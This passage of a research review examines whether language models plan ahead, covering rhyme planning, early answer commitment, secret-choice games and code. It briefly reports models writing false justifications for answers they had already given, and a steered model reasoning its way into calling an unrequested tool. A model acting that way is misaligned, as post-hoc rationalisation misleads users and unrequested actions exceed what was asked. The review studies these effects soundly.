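To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from two versions of the second line, the original and one written under steering. The model then finished both while being steered toward the new rhyme. If it had prepared for that rhyme when writing the steered version, it should have produced the rhyme more often when finishing that version, but it did so about equally often for both. Without steering at this final step, it finished even the steered version with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

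Steering did change the words in between. In the two largest models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than a randomly resampled line did. But the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The test by Nainani and colleagues doesn't check whether they do, so under that test the result could have counted as evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen did find hints of planning over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features in children's stories, the model sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "a recurring dream". But only about 10% of its outputs made sense and contained both the intended word and earlier words adapted to fit it.

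### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines with similar meanings and different rhymes, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They patched one hidden state at a time from the "fear" line into the "fright" line and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". They drew 20 lines from each pair at every layer.

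In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the hidden state at "fright", the last word of the first line, changed the rhyme in the early layers but mostly stopped working around layer 30. Replacing the hidden state at the line break began to work at about the same depth and worked best at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the hidden state at the last word changed the rhyme, but replacing it at the line break had almost no effect, although probes could decode the rhyme there. When Ma and Rui replaced the line break's hidden states in all layers at once, Gemma-3-27B took the new rhyme 67% of the time, and no other model did so more than 7% of the time.

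The effect comes mainly from five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which move information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads pass along gave the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

With only five pairs, whose individual success rates at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%, any interval calculated from them is unreliable. But Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors, using ten rhyme families and 20 test lines for each pair of families they steered between. At the line break, steering worked 85% to 95% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The small sample is therefore unlikely to explain why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models, though it leaves uncertain exactly how much the five heads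 contribute.

Gemma-3-27B can use the line break, but doesn't need it. When Maar and colleagues prevented the model from attending to the line break while it wrote the second line, it still rhymed and prepared its rhymes well. Blocking attention to only the last word of the first line also did little harm. The model stopped rhyming properly only when they blocked both.

Ma and Rui's prompts also included the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model could not change those words to suit a new rhyme. The researchers didn't measure whether the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme. Their results therefore concern where a model keeps the information that determines the rhyme, and don't establish whether any model plans backward.

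### A replication at a different position

In small models, the line break does not seem to affect the rhyme. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) at first reported replicating the Claude result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, suppressing features for words ending in "-out" and adding one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about one in twenty million to 46%. As in Claude, the intervention worked at only one position.

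But that position was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyming word. Steering the model toward "around" there would change the next word whether or not the model had planned anything. Jacopin corrected the paper in July 2026 to say that the position differs from the one in Claude and that the line break has no effect in these models. The corrected version also narrows a claim that only transcoder features can redirect a rhyme, because Maar and colleagues had done it with ordinary steering vectors.

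*Planning or Improvisation?*, a follow-up from September 2026, covers four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin added a feature for a rhyming word at the line break and let the model write the whole next line. In 703 of 720 samples, the added word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. The intervention was strong enough to control the next word, but the model did not use the added word as a target for the end of the line.

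That experiment might have used the wrong features, so Jacopin also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with one from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. The experiment could have detected an effect as small as about 1.4%. This is stronger evidence against a plan at the line break than the feature experiments provide, and it agrees with what Ma and Rui found in small models. It doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, and Jacopin calls the result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" of the work on Claude.

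### Changing a cue or changing a plan

Replacing the hidden state at the last word of the first line can change a model's rhyme even if the model has no plan, because a model that improvises also uses that word to choose a rhyme. Suppose the first line ends in "fright" and an improvising model has written "and hoped that someone would" in the second. Only then does it attend to "fright" to pick a rhyme. If an experimenter has already replaced the hidden state there with one from "fear", the model gets the sound of "fear" instead and writes "appear".

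Replacing a hidden state in the earliest layers is almost the same as editing the prompt. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, the first line ended in "bliss". They replaced the layer 1 hidden state at that word with one from "joy", and the model wrote "until they all became a toy". At that depth, a hidden state still mostly represents the word the model has just read, so the example shows only that the model rhymes with the word it processes as the end of the line.

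The same explanation could also account for Maar and colleagues' most widespread result. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, typically in the lower layers, where we would expect to be able to change the model's record of that word. They infer forward planning because an early intervention changed the later rhyme in a predictable way, but changing the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with would have the same effect.

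The forward planning that Hanna and Ameisen report has the same weakness. They treat the sound "-ayed" as the planned concept, but the first line ends in "stayed", so a model that had read the line and planned nothing would also represent that sound there. In their own account of how Qwen-3 rhymes, the model retrieves the sound later.

The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own. If rhyme information there affects the output, the model must have moved it there, but it may have moved only the cue. Three of the five heads in Gemma-3-27B give at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the first line, so they could be copying "-ight" to a place where later positions can easily access it. Replacing the copy would change the rhyme for the same reason as replacing the original. Ma and Rui call the line break a planning site, which fits their definition, but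 that definition doesn't require the model to have chosen a word.

A cue can't determine which of several rhyming words the model will use. If the first line ends in "tight", both "night" and "light" fit. An intervention that switches the model from one to the other without changing the rhyme must have affected something more specific than the sound. The suppression experiment on Claude did this when it switched the model from "rabbit" to "habit", since both rhyme with "grab it".

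Maar and colleagues intervened at the line break to change the probability that the model would use a specific word, "night" or "light". They could change it by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, a weaker effect than they got with whole rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

This experiment is more relevant to the question than most of the larger ones, but its result is fragile. It used a single test line, and the vectors came from a few lines chosen because they strongly suggested one word or the other. A line that leads to "night" probably has a different subject from one that leads to "light". The vector might have changed the subject of the second line, and the model might have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end.

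### Two tests of the words in between

Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen3 models, so different models can't explain their disagreement about backward planning. They may disagree because their tests differ. In the regeneration test, the model has no access to the first line, so any preference for the rhyme has to come from the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model toward the new rhyme, so they measured whether the words in between helped when the model still had access to the first line.

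An invented example shows how much it can matter whether the model sees the first line. Suppose that good preparation raises the chance of a rhyme in "-ight" from 5% to 15% when the model can't see that line. The regeneration test would easily detect this difference over 1,000 couplets. If seeing the first line adds 5 to the log-odds of the rhyme, the chances become 89% without preparation and 96% with it, which are much harder to tell apart.

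The example doesn't fully explain the negative result for Qwen-3, because steering there succeeded only about 40% of the time. A weaker cue that raises 5% to 40% would raise 15% to about 69%, and Hanna and Ameisen would probably have noticed a gap that large. They could still have missed it if steering nearly always worked on some couplets and nearly always failed on others, averaging 40%. Their method also finds only some of the features that represent a rhyme. The most likely explanation is that Qwen-3 prepares its rhymes weakly. The results for the larger models leaned in the expected direction.

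The regeneration test is easy to pass because any score above chance counts, however small the margin. A model exceeds chance if a modest share of its lines end in stock phrases such as "in the night", or if the poem's subject favors certain words. "All 23 models plan" and "Qwen-3 does little backward planning" can therefore both be true of the same model.

The word "planning" also causes confusion between papers. Both of Jacopin's papers describe Hanna and Ameisen as having reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models use little planning when they complete couplets.

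| Study | Models | Position changed | Test passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, on one couplet | Positions before the rhyme | None: features for "habit" matter only at the last step | Improvisation |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word of the first line, or the line break | The rhyme changes, and the words in between favor it | All models plan |
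| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | End of the first line | The rhyme changes in the larger models, but the new words don't make it easier to reach | Forward planning, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Last word of the first line, and the line break | The rhyme changes from the last word in most models, and from the line break in one | Only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site at the line break |
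| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Every position in the prompt | The rhyme changes only from the end of the prompt | No plan found at the line break |

The studies disagree much more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Most of these models keep the sound of the first line available and use it late in the second. Some also prepare the last few words, and Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B can also use rhyme information at the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have chosen "rabbit" before the second line began and built the line toward it. None of the five studies shows an open model doing this with a particular word, though Gemma3 27B comes closest.

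### Size, model family and training

Larger models do better on almost every measure. In Ma and Rui's experiments, probes predicted the coming rhyme more accurately from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion (perfect accuracy is 1). In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the line break had no clear advantage.

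Some of the improvement probably comes from better rhyming. Researchers have few chances to detect preparation for a rhyme in a model that seldom rhymes, and Maar and colleagues found that all their measures of planning rise with the rhyming rate. They also measured how early in the second line steering first changed the model's predictions. Small and large models differed much less on this measure, so larger models may prepare more strongly without starting much earlier.

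Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma2 9B does but the larger Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-12B don't. Something about how Google builds or trains the Gemma models may matter. Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine a comma and the line break after it into one token, while Gemma-3 keeps them apart. This difference may not explain the results, because the first lines that Maar and colleagues print don't end in a comma, and steering at the line break was still weak in Qwen3 and Llama. Gemma's larger vocabulary could also matter. It stores about 70% of the rhyming words as single tokens, compared with 51% for the other two families, and Maar and colleagues suggest that this might help the models learn richer representations of words.

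The models' features also differ. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for words ending in "-ight" is active at a word such as "light" and again at the line break after the first line. It is inactive at the break after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to the line break in this way.

Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on Maar and colleagues' measures than their base versions. But Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B use the line break in both versions, so tuning did not create that behavior. Tuning may also raise scores simply by helping the model recognize that the prompt calls for a rhyme. In Jacopin's experiments, the base version of Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line, but it rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet.

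Hanna and Ameisen explain the late appearance of "an" by saying that ordinary training never makes a model continue from its own mistakes, an idea they take from work by Bachmann and Nagarajan. The same explanation applies to rhyme. When a model in training reaches "enduring sun and", the poet has already set up the rhyme, and the model only has to supply "rain". It can do well by looking back at the earlier text when it reaches the end of the line.

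Training on text that writers planned ahead does give a model some reason to anticipate rhymes. A poet who plans to end a line with "rain" is more likely to write "sun and" before it, so a model that foresees the rhyme can predict those words a little better. The gain at each of these earlier words is small because most words could lead to many different rhymes, but knowing the sound helps a great deal at the last word. We would therefore expect a model to learn first to look back for the rhyme sound, and only later to prepare for the rhyme, if it has capacity to spare. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that backward planning lags behind forward planning as models grow.

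Reinforcement learning could change this, because a model learns from text it has written itself and gets a lower score if it writes a line that it can't finish with a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen expect such training to put more pressure on models to plan. The higher scores of instruction-tuned models are consistent with that, but none of these studies separates reinforcement learning from other kinds of tuning. A direct test would run the "night" and "light" experiment on the same model before and after reinforcement learning on couplets. Running the experiment on larger models would also help, since the largest one in these studies has 70 billion parameters and Ma and Rui tested it only with whole rhyme families.

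## Does an early answer show a plan, or a guess the model then sticks to?

A model can become committed to an answer by writing it down, because everything it writes afterward has to fit that answer. It can also be committed before it writes anything, if its hidden states already favor one answer strongly enough to shape the reasoning. Only the second kind of commitment can be a plan, because a plan concerns words the model hasn't written yet. But the model's explanation can look the same whether the model used it to reach the answer or wrote it to defend an answer it already had.

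### Answering first and explaining afterward

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 hard yes/no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models usually answered first and explained afterward. When the answer was wrong, the explanation often included false statements that the same model labeled as false when asked about them separately.

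An explanation that follows an answer can seem planned because the answer is already in the text. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" 0.45, and that 99% of the time its explanation agrees with whichever word it wrote. The explanation would almost always fit the answer, even though the model was close to undecided before it wrote that answer.

Shkolnikov had Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B each pick one of ten options by sampling, and the choice stayed in the conversation. In about 99% of the branches that continued from there, the model preferred the option it had already named. When it explained its choice, the explanation also matched whichever option had been sampled.

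Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, so a hasty first word matters less on hard questions. But an early mistake in the reasoning can have the same effect once later steps rely on it. A model may also settle on an answer long before writing it at the end.

### Resampling from successive points

An experimenter can find out when an outcome becomes fixed by returning to each point in a text and generating the rest many times. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) did this with responses from GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. At each position $t$, the researchers tried every reasonably likely next token $w$, sampled a batch of continuations and recorded the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$, the distribution just before that token is

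$$o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w}.$$

They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in $o_t$. In one trivia question, the correct answer, "Robin Tunney", was the most likely outcome until token 34, when almost all the probability shifted to "Mia Sara". Many responses had similar changes, some at punctuation marks or spaces.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that if such minor tokens can decide an outcome, the model may not be planning its final answer. That is reasonable for those responses, at least if planning means having chosen one answer, because both actresses were still possible up to token 34.

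The equation also shows why a sudden change in $o_t$ doesn't reveal how the outcome became fixed. The value of $o_t$ is an average over the possible next tokens, so if one token makes an answer much more likely, others must make it less likely. A jump means the text has reached a word that separates the outcomes. In the accountant example, resampling would show a jump at "an" whether the model had chosen the noun or the article first.

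A flat curve is also ambiguous. If every continuation of a simple sum ends in the right answer, the model may have had the answer from the start, or it may work it out at the end of each continuation.

Resampling also has to be random, because greedy decoding from any point in a greedily decoded text reproduces the rest of that text, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues note in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026).

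### When does an answer settle during the reasoning?

Another method is to interrupt the model and make it answer at once. This measures the model's current best guess, which may differ from the answer it would have reached if left alone.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three models after every sentence and prompted them for a final answer. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after $i$ sentences, the "commitment boundary" is the sentence that raises it most:

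$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest on a set of competition math problems. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the task. In Gemma 4 26B, it often came only 13% to 23% of the way through. After the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often rechecked its work or expressed doubt, but its answer hardly changed.

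The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed a fifth of those before it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it. Since changing half the numbers after the boundary altered the answer in 28% of runs, Scalena and colleagues go too far in calling the reasoning there "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer.

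The study can't show how often models have an answer before they reason, because it left out the cases in which the model was right without any reasoning. The boundary may also be the sentence in which the model first writes the result. If a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "the total is 408", its confidence in 408 will jump at that sentence because the answer is now in the text. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes whether a model keeps writing after its answer is available from whether the written steps caused the answer.

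Zhang and colleagues looked for a preference before the answer was readable. They had Qwen3-4B write a five-line response about whether the sum of four numbers is even, ending in "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, they calculated

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

where the probabilities are those of continuing with each answer. They counted the model as committed once $\delta$ favored its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% to 12%) and never switched afterward. On average this happened 17 tokens before the verdict was readable. When the question was whether one sum was larger than another, it happened 31 tokens before, or only about five tokens into the response. The preference matched the model's eventual answer even when that answer was wrong.

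If the model had already written out the sum, a human reader could also have known the verdict 17 tokens early. This is less plausible for the comparison task, where the model had written almost nothing. But when Zhang and colleagues changed hidden states in a way that shifted $\delta$, the final answer didn't reliably change, so they don't claim to have found what controls the answer.

When a model commits to an answer also depends on how commitment is defined. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models could often give the right answer to an arithmetic problem before reasoning, but did worse when interrupted partway through and made to answer. The study counts a model as committed only from the point after which every forced answer is correct, and by this definition commitment came near the end. Some of the wrong answers in the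 middle could be due to the interruption itself, because it stops the model mid-calculation.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applied a similar rule to wrong answers. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about images incorrectly, it had settled on its final wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of cases. Some apparent early commitment will occur by chance, because the rule works backward from the final answer through four earlier checkpoints. A model that picked at random at each checkpoint would seem to have settled by the midpoint about 6% of the time with four options and 25% of the time with two.

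### Is the answer there before the reasoning starts?

Turpin and colleagues biased models toward wrong answers in 2023. The models may have held those answers before they began to reason, as Maar and colleagues infer. But the bias could also have pushed each reasoning step slightly toward the wrong answer, without the model representing that answer anywhere.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a clearer case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The attribution graph suggested that it had found 0.8 by working backward from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. A later step therefore shaped an earlier one, as in backward planning. But the user supplied the target, so this doesn't show that Claude picks answers early on its own.

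In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes/no question without such hints. They used a probe to predict each model's final answer from its hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning. The table gives averages over the five models. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

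| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behavior | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sports | 72% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.75 |

The probe did best where reasoning hardly helped. That makes sense if the models answer easy questions immediately and work out harder ones as they write. But the hidden state may contain only a judgment about the question, such as that a sentence is implausible, which the model later turns into an answer. Cox and colleagues accept this description. The directions they found seem to represent concepts such as "impossible" more than a particular answer.

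The researchers also tested how easily the models' answers could be changed. Replacing the reasoning with "..." changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so most answers didn't depend on the written reasoning. But an answer that can be decoded in advance can still be easy to change. When the researchers inserted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, which the probe had predicted almost perfectly.

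Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than equally strong steering in random directions. Some of the steered responses invented facts. One model, steered toward "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player. Other responses stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues added the steering vector at every token the model wrote, including the answer, so some of the effect may have come from changing the answer at the last moment. In the one reasoning model they tested, they had some success decoding the answer but little success changing it.

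Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the models' decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a function that adjusts a speaker's volume. A probe predicted this decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both test sets. This early prediction matched the prediction made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

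One test set mixed requests that matched the available tools with requests that didn't. A probe could do well on it by detecting whether a suitable tool existed, which the prompt already determined.

The researchers then built a steering vector from the hidden states before the reasoning. At the highest strength, it flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction, while a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering, it produced reasoning that justified setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

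But they added this vector throughout the response as well. On one test set, it made Qwen3-4B call an unwanted tool in 62% of cases with reasoning and only 29% without. If the vector had only changed a decision the model had already made, we wouldn't expect reasoning to matter so much. Some of the effect probably came through the text, with each steered sentence making the next more likely to favor the tool. These experiments show that the vector can influence a decision, but they don't isolate the influence of the hidden state before the reasoning. Adding the vector only to that state would be a better test.

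### Can a model keep a choice it never writes down?

In most of these experiments, the prompt determined the right answer, so a model could work it out again at any time. But when someone asks a model to think of a number, every number is equally acceptable, so the model's later replies would agree with each other only if it made a choice and kept it.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation into a side branch and asked which one the model had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed from one turn to the next 43% of the time for numbers and 23% of the time for objects. All the models they tested changed their answer at least once in nearly every game.

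Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal goal. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no goal to drift, because asking the model about its choice could have prompted it to make one. In his version of the game, the models could keep to a choice only if it was in their text. Without one, their answers were spread across all ten options. When he told them "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability and the drift almost disappeared.

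A consistent answer wouldn't prove that the model had made a hidden choice. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a chatbot that says it has chosen between rock, paper and scissors. If it always names rock, that could just be a habit. By the paper's definition, a hidden choice is a "thought" only if the visible conversation doesn't already determine it.

A model that always thought of "jazz" after the same opening could play hangman by working the word out again at every turn. The impossibility proof by Baldelli and colleagues concerns a model whose replies must suit two different secret words, but this model's replies would need to suit only "jazz". So the proof doesn't make failure inevitable, and how often models fail has to be measured.

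Four open models with 20 to 235 billion parameters stuck to a single secret word in only 2% to 12% of hangman games. When Baldelli and colleagues let them keep their private reasoning from earlier turns, this rose to between 82% and 98%. With a short private note, rewritten each turn, the rate was 76% to 100%. The player can't see these notes, but they are still text that the model wrote and can reread. When Qwen3 32B played a patient with a secret illness, however, it stayed consistent in at most 20% of games, even with its private reasoning or any kind of note.

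Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a test that needs no side branches. They told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then, in separate conversations, asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If the model chooses number $x$ with probability $P(x)$ before the question and answers honestly, it says "yes" to $x$ with exactly that probability, so

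$$\sum_{x=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } x\text{?"}) = \sum_{x=1}^{10} P(x) = 1.$$

The sum was below 0.1 for 11 of the 17 models, so they denied almost every number. A model honestly reporting a hidden choice would not do that, though a strong tendency to say "no" could also conceal a choice. Three models scored within 0.2 of 1, but so would a model that says "yes" a tenth of the time whatever the number. One of the three, a version of GPT-4o, scored 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty, which suggests that its score near 1 was a coincidence.

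In Huang and colleagues' second game, a model had to think of an object and answer questions comparing it with others, for example by weight or length. GPT-4o contradicted itself after 75 questions on average and got through all 250 in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden choice. But when they told GPT-4o the chosen object at every step, it lasted only 68 questions on average, though it completed 21% of games. When they also gave it the correct rankings of all the objects, it still completed only 27.5%. Much of the failure must therefore come from difficulty with the comparisons or with long conversations.

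These games are weak evidence against rhyme planning. In the carrot couplet, the first line makes "rabbit" a better ending than most words, so the model's choice of it need not be arbitrary. A request for a secret number doesn't favor any one number so clearly.

### Later tokens in computer code

The start of a line of code often makes sense only because of what comes later. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved. They applied the same test that had found only improvisation in the carrot couplet.

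In the most convincing example, Gemma wrote a program to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. The program began by sorting the list with `digits.sort()`. Features promoting "sort" were active just before Gemma wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed those features, the program began with "max_num =" and never sorted the list. "Digits" is a useful first word only if the model is about to do something with the list, much as "an" is useful only before a word like "accountant".

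Another exercise asks for a list of pairs sorted by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Gemma writes the name of the list, a comma, and then an instruction ending in `x[1]`. A feature that promotes "1" influenced the model's choice of the comma, eight tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket right after the list's name and left out the instruction.

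In a third, much weaker example, the task is to find the n-th tetrahedral number, and the correct formula includes `(n+2)`. Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the task description, in the model's first layer. If the description names the tetrahedral number after "find", as it usually does, the hidden state at "find" can't contain anything about it, because attention gives each token access only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppressing the feature changed the program, but probably not by removing a plan for this formula. Nainani and colleagues also found some features for which only one of the ten most promoted tokens appeared later in the program and the others seemed unrelated to the task.

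They could label only 24 of the 60 exercises, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They report that the model switches between planning and improvising across similar exercises and even from one token to the next, and they found no clear rule for when it does each. With 36 exercises unlabeled, these counts give a poor estimate of how often the model plans.

The "can't say" cases show why labeling is hard. In one, suppressing the "for" features broke the program in a way that met the formal test, but "for" was already in the prompt. In another, suppressing the minus-sign features produced nonsense. The tetrahedral exercise counted as planning at one token, but at another the intervention made the model write little except "the".

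Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 labeled exercises to the base version of the model, which has no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), but the planning exercises may simply have been harder. The base model also showed signs of planning, sometimes toward the wrong token. In the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign gave the correct program. In the digits exercise, the signs pointed to "max", and the model never sorted the list. Suppressing "sort" in the tuned model produced the same wrong program.

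## What would make a behavioral test of planning more telling?

A sign is good evidence of planning only if it would be much less likely without planning. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the sign $s$ if the model plans, divided by its probability if the model doesn't. Multiplying the earlier odds of planning by this ratio gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{plan} \mid s)}{P(\text{no plan} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{plan})}{P(s \mid \text{no plan})} \times \frac{P(\text{plan})}{P(\text{no plan})}.$$

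Suppose (all numbers here are invented) that we start from even odds that a model plans, then see it write "a" or "an" correctly for the noun that follows. A planning model does this 95% of the time, and a model without a plan does it 85% of the time, because it can choose a noun to fit the article it has already written. The correct article therefore raises the probability that the model plans from 0.50 to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 0.53. Seeing a sign that appears in 80% of cases with planning and 20% without would raise it from 0.50 to 0.80, even though a planning model fails to show that sign one time in five.

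### Why a thousand repeats may not help

Repeated observations of a weak sign can add up to stronger evidence. For example, if every model without a plan matched its articles and nouns 85% of the time, 20 matches in a row would raise our belief that a model had a plan to about 0.90.

But "no plan" covers several different models. Suppose we split its probability equally between a model with shaky grammar, which matches 75% of the time, and a fluent model that writes the article first and then finds a noun to fit, which matches 95% of the time. The average is still 85%, so one match still takes us to 0.53. After a thousand phrases with about 950 matches, we can dismiss the shaky model, but the fluent one fits the data exactly as well as planning does. Our belief in planning therefore settles at 0.50/(0.50 + 0.25), or about 0.67, however many more phrases we test.

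The repeats measure very precisely how often the model matches, but nobody disputed that rate. To get above 0.67, we need a test on which the fluent model and the planning model would behave differently.

We also need to measure how often the sign appears without planning, because guessing is risky. Schönmann and colleagues measured this rate on the sounds of speech, which can't predict anything. For articles, a researcher could use a program that picks each word using counts of three-word sequences in ordinary text. Its match rate would show how much agreement to expect from a system with no representation of later words.

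### Tests on which rival explanations disagree

One such test uses greedy decoding on prompts where the most likely noun takes one article but the combined probability of all the candidate nouns favors the other. Models lean toward "a", so the best prompts are those where the most likely noun takes "an" and the combined probability favors "a". If a model writes "an" on many of these, it probably isn't just adding up the nouns' probabilities, although training that sharpened those probabilities could have the same effect. Writing "a" is less informative, because a model that represents all the candidate nouns and weighs them correctly will write "a", and it may still be planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it.

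With invented words, a model can't rely on memorized pairs of article and noun. Kim and Lee created such words by editing a model's embeddings, but an experimenter without that access could define one in the prompt. For example, the prompt could say that the tool for peeling chestnuts is called "orple" and later continue, "What she used on the chestnuts was". If the model writes "an orple", but "a dorple" when the tool is called "dorple" instead, it can't have learned the article from descriptions of chestnut peelers. However, the word is already in the prompt, so the model may only be using its first letter there to choose the article.

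Kim and Lee also ran their test on a Korean particle and a Turkish suffix, which come after the word that determines their form. Both models shifted to the right form, but they didn't have to anticipate anything because that word was already there. Passing a test with invented words therefore shows that a model has learned a general rule, but not that it applies the rule to a word it hasn't yet written.

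Forcing a wrong article tests whether the model chose the noun to fit the article. If it then writes "a accountant", it didn't, though this may only mean that it gives little weight to agreement. A detour such as "a qualified accountant" is poor evidence that the model kept to a planned noun, because a left-to-right sampler with no plan can produce the same phrase. In the earlier example, where one noun in five has an adjective, such a sampler uses an adjective in 11% of the cases where it reaches "accountant" after "an". After "a", it does so in every case, because it can't reach "accountant" without one.

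Forcing an article also makes the model continue text it might not have written, which can distort the next step for unrelated reasons. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked it to continue the list. When the true mean was 10, the first number the model added averaged -1.9, and later numbers moved back toward the true mean. When the model continued a list of 64 numbers it had produced itself, the first new number averaged 9.4. Qwen-2.5-7B had a smaller bias, and having it continue its own numbers didn't significantly reduce that bias.

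Yan and colleagues think the model begins with a biased plan for the whole sequence and revises it as it writes. But a model that picks one number at a time could also start badly and improve. Either way, relying on the first word after a supplied fragment is risky. Forcing the right article on a comparison set of prompts would at least show how much of the effect comes from the forcing.

The regeneration test for rhymes by Maar and colleagues hides the first line. It can rule out that the model ignores the rhyme until the last word, but the line may still suit the rhyme because of its subject. The test needs only text, so it would also work on a closed model. A group of people could even fill in the missing word instead of the original model, as in a cloze survey, which would show whether the line prepares for its rhyme in a way that other readers can use.

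The most promising design uses matched prompts that differ only in what they require later. In an invented example, "In American English, the machine that carries people between floors is called" should lead to "an elevator", and the same prompt with "British" should lead to "a lift". A model that has only learned to associate the description with one article will write that article both times and be right at most once. Sion used the same reasoning for the matched mazes.

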